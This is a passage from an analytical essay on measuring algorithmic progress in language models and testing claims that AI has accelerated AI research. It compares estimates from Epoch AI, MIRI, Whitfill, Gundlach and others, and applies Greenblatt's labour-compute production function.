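| 1.1 | 1.2 times | 5.5-fold |
| 1.4 | 1.7 times | 14-fold |
| 1.9 | 2.6 times | 70-fold |
| 2.9 | 4.4 times | about 1,700-fold |

At the bottom of the range, a moderate increase in spending on training would be enough to explain the acceleration, and an outsider without Anthropic's compute figures could not rule that out. From 1.9 upwards, compute alone is not a believable explanation. Lorica reports that METR, which saw the company's figures, is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

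People were already using the same reasoning informally. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post about the length of tasks models can complete, notes that progress sped up in 2024 and 2025 although developers were not increasing compute any faster than before. It concludes that models had become more compute-efficient than they would otherwise have been. The formula quantifies this inference, and the result depends on b.

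### Estimating b from models of one generation

The cleanest way to estimate b is to compare models that a developer trained at about the same time, with the same methods and data, but at different sizes. Software efficiency is the same for all these models, so any difference in their scores comes from compute.

For example, Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 on the same amount of text, so the larger one took about ten times the compute. In Epoch AI's data they score 94.5 and 113.6, which gives a b of about 19 points per OOM. Llama 3.1, released a year later, came in versions from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, a fiftyfold range of compute, or 1.7 OOM. The smallest and largest versions score 115.5 and 127.7, which gives a b of only 7.2.

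The choice between these two families changes the answer enormously:

| Source of b | b (points per OOM) | Software growth if the index rises 15.5 points a year | Rise in the residual at a slope ratio of 1.9 | Yearly compute growth needed to explain it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 7.2 | 36-fold | 2.2 times | 350-fold |
| Illustrative baseline | 11.2 | 6-fold | 2.6 times | 70-fold |
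| Llama 2 | 19 | 1.6-fold | 4.4 times | 22-fold |

Depending on which b is used, software efficiency grows 36-fold a year or barely at all. But the last column shows that even with the Llama 2 value, training compute would have to grow 22-fold a year to produce a 1.9-fold speedup by itself. An analyst can therefore be quite unsure how fast software is improving and still be confident that software progress has sped up.

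Ho and colleagues estimated the slope more carefully, by fitting a line through four models in each of three Llama generations. Converted to ECI points, their slopes are about 10 for the first LLaMA, 11 for Llama 2 and 7 for Llama 3.1, averaging about 9. The Llama 2 figure is far below the 19 points in the two-model comparison, probably in part because of noise. Epoch AI's interval for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 runs from 68 to 103.

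The low slope for Llama 3.1 puzzled Ho and colleagues, who suspected a problem with the data but found no good reason to leave the family out. Alternatively, extra compute may raise scores less at larger scales. Within Llama 3.1, going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters gains about 10 points per OOM, while going from 70 billion to 405 billion gains about 3.5. If b is that low near the frontier, the usual estimates of software progress there are too low. But the error bars on these scores are wider than the differences between them, so the decline could also be due to chance.

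A rough check also suggests that 11.2 is too high. Epoch AI found that the best non-reasoning models have gained only 6 points a year since September 2024. At 11.2 points per OOM, fourfold annual growth in compute should have produced 6.8 points a year even without better software. Either b is lower, or developers slowed compute growth for these models, or better software added nothing to them, which is hard to believe.

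All of this evidence comes from Meta's open models, the largest of which dates from 2024. Applying it to Claude means assuming that Anthropic gets the same return from extra compute as Meta did, even though Claude is several generations newer and trained with much more reinforcement learning. The companies that could check this assumption have not published scores and compute for a full range of model sizes.

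### Tracking the compute needed for a fixed capability

A common way to estimate software progress without b is to pick a capability level, find the first model to reach it, and then look for later models that reached it with successively less compute. The slope of a line through these models' compute over time shows how fast the compute requirement is falling.

The method is simple, but its result is very sensitive to the capability level chosen. For open models, anyone can estimate training compute from model size and training data. Llama 3.1 405B was the first open model to reach 127 ECI points, in July 2024, with 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP. In December 2024, Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 130.8 with about 14 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, or 8.4×10²³ FLOP. The compute needed to reach 127 points had fallen 45-fold in under five months, a rate of more than 10,000-fold a year.

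If the level is lowered to 125 points, the first open model to reach it is DeepSeek-V2, which scored 125.5 in May 2024 with about 1.0×10²⁴ FLOP. Phi-4's training compute was lower by less than a fifth, which implies that the compute needed fell about 1.4-fold a year. Moving the level by two points changes the estimate by a factor of thousands, and the error bars on each of these scores are more than ten points wide.

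In an even more extreme example from Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and took roughly a fifth of the compute. Because two different companies trained the models, the gap is almost no evidence of how much anyone learned in that month. Treating it as a monthly rate of progress would imply a 5¹²-fold improvement over a year, or about 240 million-fold.

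Averaging results across many capability levels reduces the problem. Ho and colleagues sorted models into overlapping bands of capability, each 0.3 units wide (about 7 ECI points). In each band they started from the earliest model, kept the later ones that set a new low for compute, and fitted a line if at least three models remained. The results ranged from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold. They also measured how much capability rose among models trained with about the same compute. The median was 0.4 units a year, or about elevenfold when converted with their average slope, and individual results ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units.

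*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit research institute that works on risks from advanced AI, applies the method to models from 2023 to 2025. It combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with a different capability score, the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. The median across capability levels is a 16-fold fall per year in the compute needed to reach a given level. An average that gives more weight to levels with better data is about 60-fold (1.76 orders of magnitude). The author chose the weights by judgement, and estimates for single levels range from twofold to 30,000-fold. Some readers thought that the training of Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 had wasted compute, which made later models look too efficient. Leaving those two out lowers the average to about 44-fold and doesn't change the median. After considering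 other evidence, the author expected about a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

### Fitting a regression on compute and time

The other method uses all the models at once. A regression finds the combination of compute and release date that best predicts capability:

C = constant + b × log₁₀(training compute) + c × year

The coefficient c is the number of points that models gain each year at a fixed level of compute. Dividing c by b converts those points into orders of magnitude (OOM) of software efficiency a year. In the illustrative baseline, c is 8.7 and b is 11.2, so software efficiency grows by 0.78 OOM a year.

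Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues used a version of this method in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which was for some time the standard source on the subject. They had no capability index, so they used pretraining loss. They assumed that better software makes a model behave as if it had more parameters and more training data, and that both effective quantities grow exponentially with time. Using data from 2012 to 2023, they found that the compute needed to reach a given loss fell about threefold a year. The 95% interval, later recalculated with more data, runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

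Ho and colleagues (2025) got their sixfold figure by combining a regression with the Llama comparison. They used the slope from the three Llama families to subtract the effect of compute from every model's score, then measured how fast the remainder rose among the most capable models. It rose by 0.297 units a year, which corresponds to 5.9-fold annual growth in software efficiency. Allowing for uncertainty about the slope, they put the range at 1-fold to 50-fold.

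They tried several other versions, and the estimated rate of software progress depends heavily on b. An ordinary regression, which estimates the slope and the time trend together, gives 20-fold a year (7 to 40). In that regression, tenfold compute is worth about 0.28 units of capability, compared with 0.39 in the Llama families, so software accounts for more of the progress. Fitting a single slope through all models, with no allowance for release date, gives 0.51 units and a rate of only 2.7-fold to 3.5-fold a year. They expected this last rate to be too low because newer models have both more compute and better software, so a single line through all of them attributes some of the software gains to compute.

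### Why the estimates run from 3 to 60

| Estimate | What it measures | Growth in software efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Text prediction after pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3-fold a year (1.5 to 64) |
| Ho and colleagues | Capability of the best models, with the slope from Llama families | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| MIRI | Compute needed to catch up with an earlier model, 2023–2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold |
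| Anson Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | 10-fold (80% interval 2 to 50) |

Some of the spread comes from real differences in what the estimates measure. The threefold figure covers only pretraining and ends in 2023, before reasoning models, so it omits anything developers have since learned about reinforcement learning. The newer estimates use benchmark scores, which reflect all of a model's training, but most of their compute figures cover mainly pretraining. This mismatch inflates the estimated rate.

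Catching up is also a different task from advancing the frontier. A developer trying to match an existing model knows that the goal is achievable, can often read about the methods, and can train on the older model's outputs. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. These advantages help less, if at all, when a developer is trying to build something better than every existing model. Catch-up rates are the right figures for predicting when a small company will be able to afford today's best capabilities, but a test of Anthropic's claims concerns the frontier, so 60-fold is probably much too high as a starting point.

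The frontier rate is harder to observe. It depends on how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match this year's best model, and nobody uses that much compute on outdated methods. Analysts have to extrapolate the old methods' performance along a straight line, which raises the question of b again.

If developers train their models to do well on the tests in the index, measured progress will be faster than real progress. Ho and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing benchmarks that AI companies publish results for with benchmarks that the companies ignore. Models scored 0.12 units (about three ECI points) higher on the benchmarks that companies publish results for, a difference that chance could explain. Anson Ho still thinks the possibility should lower the estimates slightly.

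Anson Ho's tenfold estimate is a rough judgement made after reviewing these studies. Simpler comparisons also point to rapid progress. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about the same training compute as GPT-3 from 2020 and does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI uses this pair to calculate an improvement of between twofold and fivefold a year. The evidence is hard to reconcile with no software progress, but it does not settle whether the rate is threefold or thirtyfold a year.

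Uncertainty about how fast software efficiency was growing matters less for a test of speedup than one might expect. Suppose that the index rises 15.5 points a year and compute grows fourfold, as in the baseline. If software efficiency was growing threefold a year, a slope ratio of 1.9 means that the residual has risen to 3.0 times its baseline value. If it was growing 60-fold, the residual has risen to 2.2 times its baseline value. A 20-fold difference in the starting rate therefore changes the predicted rise by less than half.

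### Compute and time rise together

A regression can separate the effects of compute and time only if they sometimes move apart, and for most of the history of language models they have not. Suppose that training compute grew by exactly 0.60 OOM every year, for every developer, while the index rose by exactly 15.5 points. All of the following would then fit the data perfectly:

| b (points per OOM) | Points a year from compute | Points a year from software | Growth in software efficiency |
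|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.0 | 12.5 | 316-fold |
| 11.2 | 6.7 | 8.8 | 6-fold |
| 20 | 12.0 | 3.5 | 1.5-fold |

More models of the same kind would still not let an analyst tell which row is correct. That requires exceptions, such as small models released late or large ones released early. Ho and colleagues used the Llama families because Meta released models of very different sizes on the same day.

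Exceptions also occur at the frontier. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a collection of the group's work on the subject, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, because it had concentrated on post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 still scores 12.8 points higher on the public index. Because training compute fell, by the formula software accounts for slightly more than the whole gain. With b at 11.2, that is a software gain of at least 1.1 OOM in half a year. But the two models differ in much more than their date and training compute. Unlike GPT-4.5, GPT-5 reasons at length before it answers, so OpenAI was also using more compute for each answer.

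*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that growth in compute, rather than the passage of time, may explain most measured algorithmic progress, because some improvements help more in larger training runs. If so, the coefficient on time partly reflects the steady growth of compute and overstates how much software would improve if that growth stopped.

### When developers differ

The models that used more or less compute than the trend for their date come from particular developers, which had reasons for departing from it. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this can badly distort the results. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) assumed that software quality depends only on the date, which means all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill points out that this would rule out Anthropic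 having better algorithms than xAI in 2025, or xAI having better ones than a university.

Such differences would do no harm if they had nothing to do with how much compute and data each developer uses. But developers choose how much to use after they have seen how well their methods work. To show the consequences, Whitfill simplifies the 2024 model so that loss depends only on the amount of training data, the year and the developer:

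ln(loss) = constant − β × ln(data) − g × year − β × ε

Here β measures how much extra data reduces the loss, g measures how much the loss falls each year with the same data, and ε is how far a developer's software is ahead of that year's average. The rate of software progress is g / β. Nobody observes ε, so the regression leaves it out, and its effect ends up in the other coefficients.

The direction of the error depends on which developers use the most data:

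- If those with the best software also use the most data, perhaps because they are good at data engineering too, their low losses look like the result of data. The estimate of β is then too high and the rate of software progress too low.
- If those with the best software use less data, perhaps because they can lead the market without it, data looks less useful than it is. The estimate of β is too low and the rate of software progress too high.

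Whitfill finds some evidence for the second case. Controlled experiments, in which researchers vary the data and keep the algorithms fixed, give a β of around 0.37, compared with around 0.04 in the 2024 paper. Since β is in the denominator, using the higher value would make the estimated rate of software progress about nine times slower.

The factor of nine applies to the exponential growth rate, not the yearly multiple. Threefold growth a year is 0.48 OOM, and a ninth of that is 0.053 OOM, so the correction would reduce software progress from threefold a year to about 13% a year. Whitfill calls the correction a first-pass estimate and lists selection as only one of many possible reasons for the gap between 0.37 and 0.04. The 2024 paper attributed the gap to the scale of the models in its data. Growth of 13% a year is also hard to reconcile with cases such as gpt-oss-20b, so the full correction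 is probably too large.

A simulation shows that even much milder selection would bias the estimate. Whitfill took the real dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 paper, generated artificial losses with software progress set at 45% a year, and ran the regression a thousand times for each degree of correlation between software quality and data. The regression gave 16.5% a year when the correlation was 0.5 and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much developers are assumed to differ, and Whitfill warns against taking them too seriously. Anson Ho, the 2024 paper's first author, accepted the objection and called it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

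The objection is weaker against a test that follows one developer. If b is estimated from models of one generation, the formula is only a subtraction and involves no comparison between developers. The developer may well have trained smaller models because its software was good, but the subtraction is still correct because it is based on the compute the developer actually used. The problem returns if the analyst estimates b from a regression across the industry, or measures the growth of the index from whichever model is best at the time.

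The second mistake is easy to make because the leading developer changes. nostalgebraist notes that the industry's frontier sped up about twofold in 2024, but that almost all of the acceleration was OpenAI's. Anthropic accelerated by about as much in late 2025, and its models have since taken the lead. A residual calculated from the frontier would describe OpenAI for part of that period and Anthropic for the rest, so an analyst comparing earlier and later residuals could be comparing two companies.

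Whitfill suggests two ways to estimate b without selection bias. One is to run experiments that vary compute and algorithms separately. The other is to find events that change how much compute a developer uses for reasons unrelated to the quality of its software. A late delivery of chips might qualify, if it forced a developer to train a smaller model than planned.

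## What the residual contains besides faster research

Suppose an analyst has accurate compute figures and the right value of b, and finds that the residual has risen. AI may have sped up the research, but the developer may also have bought more training data, adopted a new way of training or borrowed methods from a rival.

The test's result depends on whether these other sources changed. In the illustrative baseline, software efficiency grows by 0.78 OOM a year. Suppose half of that, 0.39 OOM, comes from data the developer buys. If AI doubles the speed of research while the gains from bought data stay the same, the residual rises to 1.17 OOM, only 1.5 times its old value. An analyst who expected it to double would wrongly conclude that the claimed speedup was too high. If the gains from bought data double instead and the speed of research stays the same, the residual also rises to 1.17 OOM,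 and the analyst may wrongly attribute the increase to AI speeding up research.

### Better data

Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued that much of what people call algorithmic progress is better data. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's Llama 2, but does far better on benchmarks. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on ordinary web pages. Qwen3's training data is larger and includes a lot of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which are close to what the benchmarks test. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 would do better than Qwen3 on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but no benchmark includes such questions.

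A developer that doubles its spending on training data and simulated websites will probably get better models from the same training compute, and the residual will include the improvement. Scale AI and Surge AI, which pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers, each had revenue of around $1 billion in 2025, most of it apparently from large AI developers. Developers also pay for replicas of websites such as Amazon and Airbnb, in which models can practise tasks by reinforcement learning.

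Millidge was arguing mainly from experience, and suggested checking the claim by training old and new architectures on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a very similar experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and one public dataset. They trained combinations of these with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest scale, the newest data made training 12 times more efficient than the oldest data, while the newest recipe made it 3.7 times more efficient than the oldest recipe. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the gain.

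The share at the frontier could be quite different. Patel and Han think small models benefit more from careful filtering because they have little room for useless text. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites a study in which filtering helped less as compute increased, until the best choice was not to filter at all. On the other hand, the experiment left out expert-written data, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, where developers now spend heavily. Most of its datasets were different selections from the same web crawl.

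Subtracting all of the contribution of data would be a mistake, because AI may be responsible for some of it. Ryan Greenblatt pointed out to Patel and Han that much past progress in data is the kind that automated researchers could make by trial and error, for example by filtering the text differently, training a small model and checking whether it improves. If AI agents find a better filter this way, AI has sped up research, whereas a developer that pays for twice as many worked answers has only bought more of an input. A developer could help outsiders tell these cases apart by publishing what it spends on data each year.

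### Synthetic data and distillation

Compute estimates for distilled models usually leave out the teacher's training compute. Suppose a developer trains its flagship with 10²⁶ FLOP one year. The next year it trains an unreleased teacher with 4×10²⁶ FLOP and distils it into a student using 5×10²⁵ FLOP. The student performs as well as a model trained from scratch on 3×10²⁶ FLOP with the first year's methods.

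An analyst who counts only the student sees effective compute rise by 0.48 OOM while training compute falls by 0.30 OOM. The residual is 0.78 OOM, the same as a full year of software progress in the baseline. But the developer used 4.5×10²⁶ FLOP in total, 0.65 OOM more than the year before, so the residual is −0.17 OOM when the teacher is included.

It is less clear whether this error keeps growing after the switch. In the discussion of Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a commenter argued that distillation gives a large gain only once, because the distilled models then improve in step with their teachers. Byrnes replied that a better teacher allows a smaller student. For example, a 40-billion-parameter model distilled from this year's best model might match a 100-billion-parameter model distilled from last year's. If so, students will need less and less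 training compute to reach a given level of capability as long as their teachers improve, and an analyst who leaves out the teachers will overestimate the residual every year.

### Methods borrowed from rivals

In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek nearly matched OpenAI's o1 within months and with less training compute. Epoch AI's Anson Ho finds this less surprising given how fast software improves in general, especially if DeepSeek used a lot of distillation. DeepSeek's residual for those months would have been very large, even though OpenAI had done much of the underlying discovery.

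o1 was one of the first reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI has estimated that early reasoning training was worth about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute on some science and mathematics benchmarks. A developer on the baseline path that copied the method within a single year would therefore show a residual of 1.78 OOM instead of 0.78, or 2.3 times as much, without its own researchers having become any faster.

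This error always makes a follower's research look faster than it is. The leading developer has less to copy but can still be behind rivals in one important method, so an analyst also needs to know when those rivals first used the methods behind a jump.

### Improvements that grow with scale

If a developer already uses a method that helps more in larger training runs, the developer's measured software efficiency rises whenever it trains a bigger model, even though nobody has discovered anything new.

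*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, starts from an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues removed known improvements from a small model one at a time, they could explain less than a tenfold gain. Improvements they took from the literature accounted for less than another tenfold gain. Multiplying the individual effects of the four main refinements to the Transformer since 2017 gives a 3.4-fold gain, but removing all four at once showed only a 1.3-fold gain.

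The researchers then compared the Transformer with its predecessor, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), at different scales. Their experiments used about 10¹³ to 10¹⁸ FLOP, with the LSTM runs staying below 10¹⁷, and the largest Transformer had 29 million parameters. An LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times as much to match one trained with 3×10¹⁶ FLOP. A revised version of the paper gives ratios of 7.9 and 29, which imply that the Transformer's advantage grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute.

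The total gain since the LSTM is 21,400-fold when extrapolated to 2×10²³ FLOP, which the paper treats as the frontier in 2025. Two innovations account for 91% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. The Transformer contributes a factor of 846, and a correction to how developers divide compute between model size and training data contributes a further factor of nearly 10. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues had recommended spending most additional compute on larger models, but the *Chinchilla* paper showed in 2022 that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. The mistake wasted little compute in the small training runs of 2020 but wasted more as the runs grew.

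#### Why a steeper curve looks like new progress

Suppose a developer's old method gains 10 index points from each tenfold increase in compute, while a new one gains 14. Both methods score 100 at 10²³ FLOP. The developer adopts the new method and from then on only trains larger models.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Score, old method | Score, new method | Compute the old method would need to match the new one | Apparent gain in software efficiency |
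|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 100 | 100 | 10²³ | none |
| 10²⁴ | 110 | 114 | 2.5×10²⁴ | 2.5-fold |
| 10²⁵ | 120 | 128 | 6.3×10²⁵ | 6.3-fold |
| 10²⁶ | 130 | 142 | 1.6×10²⁷ | 16-fold |

The method is the same in every row, yet an analyst who took b from the old models would conclude that software efficiency keeps growing. If training compute grows by 0.60 OOM a year, the index gains 8.4 points, which the analyst converts to 0.84 OOM of effective compute. The residual is 0.24 OOM a year, a factor of about 1.7.

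As long as compute grows at a steady rate, this error adds the same amount to the residual every year and can't produce a false speedup. But suppose the developer starts to increase compute by 1.2 OOM a year. The index now gains 16.8 points a year, which the analyst converts to 1.68 OOM, and the residual doubles to 0.48 OOM. The calculation was supposed to remove the effect of compute, but it makes faster compute growth look like faster research. Slower compute growth would cause the opposite error and could hide a real speedup.

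An analyst who estimated b from models that use the new method would get 14 points per OOM and a residual of zero. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a similar example with real methods. A series of increasingly large modern Transformers appears to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but shows a constant twofold advantage, and therefore no progress, when compared with slightly simpler Transformers.

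Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe an extreme case. The usual assumption is that capability C equals A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, so anyone can calculate A by dividing C by T. Suppose instead that:

C = min(A, T) × T

Better algorithms now help only when there is enough compute to use them. Once algorithm quality A exceeds training compute T, capability equals T², and dividing it by T gives T. The residual, which is meant to measure algorithm quality, then equals training compute, so it grows exactly as fast as compute does. AI could double the speed of research in this situation without raising the residual, because the developer couldn't use the new algorithms until it had more compute.

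#### How much of this applies to current models

Cunningham and colleagues consider the evidence against the simple A × T model conclusive. Anson Ho of Epoch AI takes the finding seriously, but objects that it depends on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude, from experiments at 10¹⁸ FLOP or below to models at 10²³. For the LSTM, the gap is six orders of magnitude. The frontier is even further away, since training Llama 3.1 405B took nearly 200 times as much compute as the paper's largest extrapolation.

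Small errors in the slopes cause very large errors in the estimated gain over such distances. The revised paper estimates a 3,360-fold gain by 2023, but changing the difference between the LSTM and Transformer slopes by 25% either way gives a range of 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning large Transformers than large LSTMs, so better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. But even the low estimate is a substantial gain, and the pattern within the tested range is clear.

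For a test that compares 2025 with 2026, it matters more whether methods' scaling curves are still getting steeper. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found little difference in slope between Transformers with 2017-style components and modern ones. The three Llama generations show no steepening on the capability index either. This suggests that scale dependence explains long-run software progress better than it explains recent changes.

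There are two reasons for doubt. The paper assumed that mixture-of-experts designs give a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute, reaching sevenfold at 10²² FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. Forethought also thinks reinforcement learning probably works better at larger scales, because a model has to succeed at a task sometimes before training can reward it, but nobody has published a convincing measurement of this effect.

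Forethought also gives a rough idea of how much of the past trend depended on growing compute. If developers had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the paper's results imply a 155-fold gain between 2017 and 2025 instead of 21,400-fold, and nearly all of that would still have come from replacing the LSTM. Software efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. But the past may be a poor guide to what researchers would do with fixed compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found methods suited to large training runs because they were planning them. With a fixed budget, they would have had more reason to look for methods that work well at their existing scale.

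Better data and scale dependence are compatible explanations because they concern different measurements. The scaling experiments measured how well models predict a fixed kind of text, and better training data improves that only slightly, while it improves benchmark scores much more. Ho thinks both matter, but that data better explains why capabilities improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute.

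### The acceleration of 2024

The residual test would have given a false positive in 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index rose 90% faster from April 2024 than in the two years before, and growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% that October. Under the baseline, the index's slope ratio of 1.9 means a residual 2.6 times as large, which would have strongly supported a developer's claim to have doubled its research speed with AI.

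AI almost certainly did not cause the change in trend by speeding up research. Anthropic released Claude Code, its coding agent, in February 2025, ten months after the trend changed. Cunningham and colleagues note that studies from around that time did not conclusively show that AI made engineers faster. The trend more likely changed because people found a better way to train models. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, and other developers soon followed.

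In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined the change more carefully, using four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the logarithm of METR's time horizons
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

Epoch fitted eight trend shapes to each, from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a definite date. To compare the shapes, Epoch fitted each one to the early data, checked its predictions for the following six months, then added the next data point and repeated. This penalises a flexible curve that follows past data closely but predicts badly.

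On the first three measures, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the data don't establish a precise growth rate or rule out a more gradual change. On WeirdML, a single straight line was best. That could be because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions developers have not trained for. It could also be because the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

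The label "reasoning models" also covers several changes that arrived together. Developers began to use more reinforcement learning, models wrote out long chains of reasoning, and each answer used more compute. The timing of the gains also doesn't perfectly match the arrival of reasoning models. In Epoch AI's data, the best score rose only 1.5 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, then 15 points by December, when OpenAI released the full version of o1. About five of those 15 points came in May with Gemini 1.5 Pro, before any reasoning model was available. The error bars are wide enough that this early rise may mean little, but something besides reasoning could have contributed.

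The three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and so reward a model for correct ones. One would expect a new training method to produce an acceleration limited to such tasks. This pattern is weaker evidence against an AI speedup, because AI agents may also be most useful for research on tasks that are easy to check.

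A doubling of the index's growth rate therefore does not show that AI caused the increase, even when compute growth is unchanged. The same problem can arise years later for a developer that is slow to adopt a new method, and some critics say this happened at Anthropic in late 2025. An analyst needs to look for new training methods around the date of the change and ask whether AI tools were good enough at that date to have caused it.

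### Is there a steady rate to speed up?

The test compares the residual with a normal rate of software progress. Byrnes, who has no experience training language models, doubts that there has been a steady stream of efficiency improvements to measure. Byrnes thinks the Transformer and the *Chinchilla* correction were important, but that all other changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 add up to less than a tenfold gain, or about 30% a year. Better data also helped, by an amount that is hard to estimate. Reasoning and the ability to handle images or long documents made models more useful, but Byrnes does not think a multiple of training compute describes these changes well.

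Byrnes also questions Dario Amodei's 2025 guess that algorithmic progress had reached about fourfold a year. At that rate, seven years would bring a 16,000-fold improvement, which Byrnes finds unbelievable. Double counting may partly explain the high estimate. Suppose a developer uses 60% of its chips' peak speed, buys more chips, and falls to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. Its engineers then get back to 60%. If the developer counts their work as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and also counts all the new chips as extra compute, it counts the same improvement twice.

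The residual test avoids this problem if the analyst knows how many operations the training run performed. An outsider who estimates compute from the number of chips may still run into it. If utilisation rises from 40% to 60% but the outsider assumes 40% throughout, the estimate misses 0.18 OOM of compute growth and the residual is too high by the same amount.

Commenters challenged several of these points. One cited published utilisation figures, which ranged from 30% in 2019 to 55% in 2024, as evidence that engineers had mostly been working to keep efficiency from falling as clusters grew. They also named many recent techniques that the scaling experiments had not tested, including the Muon optimizer, which alone may be worth a twofold improvement. One of the researchers replied that the experiments deliberately covered only the period up to 2023. Byrnes raised the estimate for improvements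 to the core algorithm to about tenfold, from three- to fivefold. Another reader pointed out that Amodei's fourfold figure was for the present and need not apply to earlier years.

Participants also disagreed about what to count. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two model families from 2023 on one benchmark with about a tenth of the compute. A commenter took this as evidence of a large gain without distillation or specially targeted data. Byrnes replied that DeepMind had about 20 times as much text from books. Another commenter argued that reinforcement learning has a measurable efficiency gain because it lets a small model match a larger one trained without it, and the residual includes it on that basis. But the tasks used for that training would have been useless before the method existed, so there may be no correct way to divide the gain between data and algorithms.

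Byrnes checked the overall account against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs about $73, down from roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier, a 600-fold reduction. Byrnes's rough breakdown is sixfold from cheaper hardware, fivefold from learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from engineering and eightfold from better data. Only the algorithms and data reduce the number of operations needed, so by this breakdown software efficiency grew 40-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year. Patel and Han measured a similar rate, 1.57-fold a year, in their own small models. Both are far below the baseline rate of sixfold a year, which comes from much larger models and includes some of the gains from reasoning.

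If improvements to the core algorithm amount to only 30% a year, they contribute 0.11 OOM. If AI doubled the pace of these improvements and affected nothing else, the baseline residual would rise from 0.78 to 0.89 OOM, an increase of about 15% that could easily go unnoticed.

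## How much a claimed speedup should raise the residual

Most speedup claims are about how fast people work, while the residual measures how fast software improves. Researchers who work twice as fast don't find improvements twice as fast, because they also need compute to test their ideas. To predict how much a claimed speedup should raise the residual, an analyst needs a production function, a formula for how much progress a given mix of labour and research compute yields.

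### Labour and research compute

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research uses a simple one:

speed of software progress = (labour speedup)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Research compute here is a multiple of what the developer would have had on its earlier trend, so it equals 1 while the trend continues. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the speed of progress. Doubling labour alone multiplies the speed by 2^0.55, or about 1.46.

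In the illustrative baseline, software efficiency grows by 0.78 OOM a year and training compute by 0.60. A labour speedup of 2 raises the residual to 1.14 OOM a year. Training compute still adds 0.60, so effective compute grows by 1.74 OOM instead of 1.38, and the capability index rises only 1.26 times as fast.

| Labour speedup | Speed of software progress | Residual (OOM a year) | Growth of the index |
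|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.78 | 1 |
| 1.55 | 1.27 times | 0.99 | 1.15 times |
| 2 | 1.46 times | 1.14 | 1.26 times |
| 4 | 2.14 times | 1.67 | 1.64 times |
| 12 | 3.92 times | 3.06 | 2.65 times |

Greenblatt's estimate for Mythos Preview is 1.55, the median answer in Anthropic's March survey was 4, and Cotra mentions an informal figure of 12. Even taken at face value, a survey answer of 4 implies that the index would rise less than twice as fast.

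Greenblatt chose the exponents by judgement and considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour. The choice makes a large difference:

| Labour exponent | Index growth, labour speedup of 2 | Index growth, labour speedup of 4 | Labour speedup needed to double index growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.13 times | 1.29 times | 30 |
| 0.55 | 1.26 times | 1.64 times | 6.4 |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 1.92 times | 4.3 |

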